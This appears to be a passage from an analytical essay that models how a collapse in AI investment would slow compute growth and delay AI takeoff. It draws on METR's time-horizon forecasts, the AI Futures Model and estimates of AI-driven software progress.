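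The safest method is to put all the mechanisms into the same order equation and switch them on one at a time. Suppose firms in the three-firm contest wrongly expect the first dollar to return $3.50 instead of $3.

| Total investment | Correct beliefs | Beliefs too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | $2.0tn | $2.5tn |
| Three firms in a race | $3.0tn | $3.75tn |

Racing alone adds $1 trillion and optimism alone adds $0.5 trillion, but together they add $1.75 trillion. The extra $0.25 trillion arises because racing firms also compete for profits that don't exist. It can't be attributed to either cause alone, so a modeller should report it separately.

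Racing firms with correct beliefs get the revenue they planned for, but firms in the bottom right-hand cell expect $6.1 trillion and receive $4.2 trillion, 31% less. Their average return is still above normal, but some may be unable to repay their loans if they borrowed against the revenue they expected.

An estimate of b, the response of orders to expected returns, will be too high if racing contributed to the past orders used to estimate it, so anyone who adds a race to the model has to estimate b again. There is so little AI data that several combinations of b, racing and optimism will probably fit it equally well. These combinations can still produce quite different busts, so the modeller should run the takeoff model with each.

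## Calculating how long a bust delays takeoff

A fall in AI investment delays takeoff by slowing the growth of total compute. With fewer new chips, developers have less compute for training and experiments than they would have had, so algorithms improve more slowly and new capabilities arrive later. Halving investment does not halve the pace of AI progress, because installed chips keep running.

### From spending to compute

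Suppose an industry has 100 units of compute and normally grows 2.6-fold a year. A sixth of its chips wear out each year, and a dollar buys 40% more computing power than it did the year before. Last year the industry bought 68 units. With normal growth, it would buy 177 this year and end up with 260. If it instead spends half as much as last year, it buys 48 units (half of 68, times 1.4). Together with the 83 units that haven't worn out, that gives it 131.

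| | Normal growth | Spending halved and held there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 260 | 131 |
| After two years | 676 | 176 |

Compute still grows by about a third a year during this bust. The industry has more of it than ever, but after two years it has only about a quarter of what it would have had. (The years in the table begin when the smaller orders reach the data centres, which may be a year or two after companies cut them.)

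How long a bust delays takeoff depends on how closely AI progress follows compute. Two methods produce very different estimates, partly because they start from very different losses of compute.

### Method one: progress in proportion to compute

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ask what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

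Their model has two equations:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}X^{\lambda}$$

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is the quality of the algorithms, and X is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, experiments improve the algorithms, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

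Because of β, a constant amount of experimental compute produces slower and slower progress. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing, and that rate is then λ/β times the growth rate of the compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the growth rate of the horizon is

$$g_Y=\gamma\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)g$$

where g is the growth rate of compute and γ is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. With a λ/β of 1, ten times more compute eventually brings ten times better algorithms, so effective compute rises a hundredfold. At the estimated γ of 0.454, the horizon becomes about eight times longer.

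If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. They also test this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so any difference in their horizons should come from compute.

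On logarithmic scales, the horizon should then rise with compute in a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explains 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for models trained on more or less text than was ideal for their size. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the trend flattens somewhat at the top of that range, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

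This experiment tests only the first equation. Since the algorithms within a family are the same, it can't show whether less compute would slow the search for better ones. Other evidence suggests it would. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and concludes that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, three improvements that don't depend on scale together had the same effect as about 3.5 times more compute, while scale-dependent ones can have the same effect as 10 to 50 times more.

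The historical data also can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything that grew alongside it. Developers hired more researchers as they bought more chips, so some of the progress attributed to compute may be due to the researchers. Whitfill and colleagues check this by including research staff, whose numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves. Progress then slows by about 45% instead of 50%. At the 2.6-fold compute growth in the table, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 40%.

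### Seven years late

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending. On this projection, compute keeps growing at roughly its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. AI systems that complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the historical trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

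The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches that standard later, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed. If γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening in the experiment suggests it might, the delays become much longer. AI then reaches even one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late rather than two.

In the projection, spending never falls and compute growth never recovers, so the delay keeps increasing for as long as the forecast runs. A bust is a temporary slowdown, possibly a much deeper one, so these figures are not estimates of its effect.

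### A formula for a temporary bust

If progress is proportional to the growth of compute, the delay from a bust follows from how much growth it prevents. During a bust of T years, compute grows at a rate g_bust. At the normal rate, the same increase would have taken only T × g_bust/g_normal years. The rest of the time is lost:

$$\text{delay}=T\Big(1-\frac{g_{\text{bust}}}{g_{\text{normal}}}\Big)$$

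The growth rates in this formula are natural logarithms of annual growth factors, so 2.6-fold growth counts as 0.96 a year. In the example, compute rises from 100 to 176 over two years, or 0.28 a year. The delay is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.28/0.96), or 1.4 years. The task time horizon doubles once during the two-year bust, which normally takes seven months, so it ends up 17 months behind.

Falling chip prices account for part of this result. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing power every year, the industry would have 132 units after two years, and the delay would be 1.7 years, assuming the same normal growth. A complete stop in orders for two years would shrink the stock to 69 units and delay progress by up to 2.4 years, since the industry would first have to replace what had worn out.

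The formula assumes that growth returns to normal after the bust. If investors instead rush back and compute grows fourfold in the first year of the recovery, the delay shrinks by more than five months.

The formula also assumes that algorithms slow down as soon as compute does, although they build on all past research, including the large experiments run during the boom. With λ and β both set to 0.5 for illustration, algorithms are only 5 months behind when the two-year bust ends, while compute is 17 months behind. If the two are weighted equally, capability is 11 months behind. That delay grows to about 15 months over the next three years and later approaches 17. A milestone due soon after a bust would therefore be delayed by less than the formula predicts.

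For a more complicated path, a modeller can use Whitfill and colleagues' web tool, which converts any path of compute or spending into time horizons.

### Method two: losing nine-tenths of the compute

Researchers have also used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much longer takeoff would last if an AI company had a tenth as much compute for research and development. The company cuts its compute when it reaches a given milestone, then keeps its hardware fixed. In the comparison case, it also keeps its hardware fixed from that milestone, but without the cut. In simulations, the company with less compute progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

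Calculating the delay requires distinguishing a flow from a stock. *GATE*, Davidson's model and the standard AI Futures Model all add up the compute developers have used for training over the years and multiply the total by the quality of today's algorithms. This works reasonably well when both grow smoothly, but gives wrong results after a sudden cut.

Suppose a company has put 100 units of compute into its best AI system and normally adds 100 a year, but a bust cuts this to 10 a year. If a takeoff model also divides the 100 units already spent by ten, it overstates the slowdown, because the system suddenly becomes much worse in the model even though the company still has it. Leaving the 100 units in place understates the slowdown. If algorithms then became twice as good, the model would count the 100 units as 200, as if the company had retrained its old system without using any chips.

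The solution is to apply better algorithms only to new training. If M is the effective compute that has gone into the best system, then

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=AC$$

After the cut, M grows by 10 units a year, or 20 once the algorithms are twice as good.

At first, capability grows a tenth as fast because the company adds a tenth as much training each year. But algorithms keep improving, so each year's training adds more than the previous year's. Eventually M grows at the same rate as A, and from then on algorithmic progress determines how fast capability grows.

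The algorithms are also improving more slowly than they would have, for two reasons. The company runs fewer experiments, so its research effort is f times lower. It also needs better algorithms to reach any given capability, because it has less hardware. If N is the overall slowdown, its algorithms at that point must be 10/N times better than those of the company with full compute, which makes the next idea harder to find by a factor of (10/N)^β. So

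$$N=f\Big(\frac{10}{N}\Big)^{\beta},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N=\big(f\times10^{\beta}\big)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

With an f of 4 and a β of 0.8, N is 6. The company needs algorithms 1.7 times better to match the other's capability, which makes further ideas 1.5 times harder to find, and 4 × 1.5 = 6. If ideas never got harder to find, N would equal f. If they got harder extremely fast, better algorithms couldn't make up for missing hardware, and N would approach 10.

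Neither input is well measured. One estimate, based on interviews and surveys, is that ten times more compute for experiments raises research effort only about 2.5-fold. For β, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a range of 0.3 to 1, which its author, Thomas Kwa, describes as an educated guess. Together these would put N between 3.4 and 5.0. But the method treats training as one continuous run, and real developers sometimes start again from scratch, which takes much longer with fewer chips.

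### Why an ordinary bust does less

A bust would rarely remove nine-tenths of the compute. Even if nobody bought another chip, wear would take almost 13 years to remove that much with six-year chips, and nearly six years with three-year chips. In the earlier example, compute grows throughout the bust, so multiplying a two-year bust by six would seriously overstate the delay.

The method can still be useful for a smaller loss of compute. Having x times less compute slows takeoff by a factor of about x^0.78 at the values of f and β above. After the two-year bust, the industry has 3.8 times less compute than it would have had, so N is 2.9. If better software drives takeoff, and takeoff is so fast that few new chips arrive during it, it lasts about 17 months instead of six.

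This delay adds to any delay before takeoff begins. The first method measures how far a bust sets AI back on its old path, while the second measures how slowly AI moves through a short period with too few chips. Reporting only an end date for takeoff would lose this distinction.

### Compared with what?

The delays calculated so far assume that compute would have kept growing at the normal rate without the bust. But the bust follows a boom, in which the same investors may have built chips earlier than anyone else would have. A calculation that leaves out the boom can therefore show a delay when the boom and bust together made takeoff happen sooner.

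Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for three years, then 1.3-fold a year for the next three. After six years it has grown about 140-fold, the same as if it had grown steadily at 2.28-fold a year. Until then, compute is higher on the boom-and-bust path.

| Compute needed (start = 1) | Year reached with boom and bust | Year reached with steady growth | Boom and bust is earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
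| 10 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 years |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 years |
| 64 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 years |
| 100 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 years |
| 140 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

If takeoff begins at 64 times today's compute, the boom brings it forward by two years, even though a bust follows immediately. The lead in algorithms lasts longer than the lead in compute, because researchers have had more compute for experiments in the meantime. With λ and β at 0.5 again, algorithms are about twice as good on the boom-and-bust path after six years, although the two paths have equal compute by then.

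A longer bust reverses the result for compute. If growth stays at 1.3-fold for another two years, compute falls 1.4 years behind the steady path.

Once a boom is under way, the right comparison for calculating how long a bust would delay takeoff is the same boom continuing without one. Judging whether return-chasing speeds up or slows down takeoff requires a comparison with the path that better-informed investors would have chosen. That path is harder to know, and its average growth may differ from that of the boom and bust together.

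Even the normal growth rate is uncertain. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figure for the latest year is 2.6-fold. METR's simple model uses 2.6-fold growth until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, falling gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. If a two-year bust reduces growth to 1.3-fold, the delay depends on the baseline as follows.

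| Normal yearly growth | Delay from a two-year bust |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 20 months |
| 2.6-fold | 17 months |
| 2-fold | 15 months |
| 1.5-fold | 8 months |

Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow even without a bust, because larger projects take longer to build. A modeller who extrapolates a boom's growth rate indefinitely would wrongly attribute that slowdown to the bust.

### When the bust begins

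A halt in compute growth causes a much longer delay if it comes early. One run of the model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reaches full automation of coding (the "Automated Coder" milestone) in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves to March 2031, a delay of only about a year.

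The later freeze still slows what follows. The step from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks, takes four years instead of 1.3. (The freeze is permanent in both cases, so a temporary bust would do less.)

By late 2026, some forecasters thought even a 2030 baseline was too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, said he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If he is right, a collapse in orders in early 2027 would come too late to delay it much, because many of that year's chips would already be installed or on their way. His view is far from a consensus, but it shows why a modeller has to vary the date of the bust as well as its depth.

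### Cheap chips and failed companies

A glut helps anyone who rents chips. A developer whose budget falls by 30% while rents fall by 50% can rent 40% more computing power. The total number of chips hasn't changed, so the extra has to come from machines that stood idle or that other customers stopped renting. Those customers may have been paying the developer for AI services, so low rents and low revenue are likely to occur together.

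Investors may also push developers to earn more from the compute they have. If a developer cuts the share it uses for research from half to a quarter and sells the rest, its research compute halves even if no chips shut down. At normal growth, that is a loss of about nine months of progress. This could matter more than a change in the number of chips, and a model that includes only total compute would leave it out.

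A company that loses compute in a bust can still finish its next AI system on time by cutting experiments instead of training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a company's research compute. On that assumption, a company that has 100 units of research compute and loses half can keep its full 10-unit training run by cutting experiments from 90 units to 40. Later systems will then have worse algorithms than they would have had without the cut.

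If a developer fails, a rival can end up with more compute. Suppose the leader has 40 of the industry's 100 units and acquires half of a failed competitor's 30. Its compute rises by 38%, about as much as it would gain in four months of normal growth. In a takeoff model that tracks only the leading project, a bankruptcy could therefore speed up progress.

The leader might gain less than this in practice. An unfinished training run may be worthless to its new owner. If the failed company's researchers scatter, its secret algorithms may be lost, or they may spread to rivals as the researchers find new jobs, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain. The loss would be greatest if the failed developer had been working on an approach that nobody else was trying.

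Progress could be unusually fast after the bust. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes how holding back one input lets others accumulate. If algorithms keep improving while developers can't afford larger training runs, developers can use all those improvements at once when investment recovers. In that model, rising investment makes takeoff significantly faster if spending hadn't reached its maximum before takeoff. So a bust could delay takeoff and also shorten it, leaving people less time to react once it begins.

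### AI that improves its own software

The first method assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms, so AI researchers can't speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only if this is approximately true, or until AI-driven software progress takes over.

The approximation that AI progress is proportional to compute may already be failing. METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that training compute had not grown faster over that period, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI itself.

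The two can be reconciled. METR's statement covers training compute, but the method also depends on compute for experiments, which may have grown faster. The index also measures something different from time horizon. Outsiders can't easily check these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Time horizons may not settle the matter either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

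If the 1.9 speedup is right, it would roughly halve the delay from a bust. This assumes that growing compute still contributes as much progress as before, and that AI researchers add another 0.9 times that amount. In the two-year bust, compute's contribution falls to about 0.3 while the AI researchers' contribution continues, because they can keep running on the chips already installed and better algorithms let each chip do more. Progress then runs at 63% of its speed without a bust, and the delay is 9 months instead of 17.

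Whether such progress could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* summarises this as roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if this number is above 1. If it is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one, and developers eventually need more hardware to keep up the pace.

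The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues quote for OpenAI imply that the loop's strength is below 1. Labour makes up about 67% of research input, and λ/β is about 0.95. If AI did all of the labour and the number of chips stayed fixed, the loop's strength would be 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64. It would have to be about 1.6 times stronger to sustain itself, though Naam thinks the gap is 5 to 10 times in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but METR was not confident in that assessment. Twelve months of fast progress also wouldn't show that the loop can run without new hardware.

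A bust would provide better evidence than any of these estimates. Compute, staff and algorithms have grown together for years, which is why researchers disagree about how much each contributes. In a bust, compute growth would fall sharply while AI systems kept doing research on the chips already installed. If progress at the leading developers slowed by as much as compute growth did, the first method would be roughly right. If it hardly slowed over two or three years, chips would matter much less than that method assumes. Early evidence would be unreliable because algorithms would still be benefiting from experiments developers ran during the boom.
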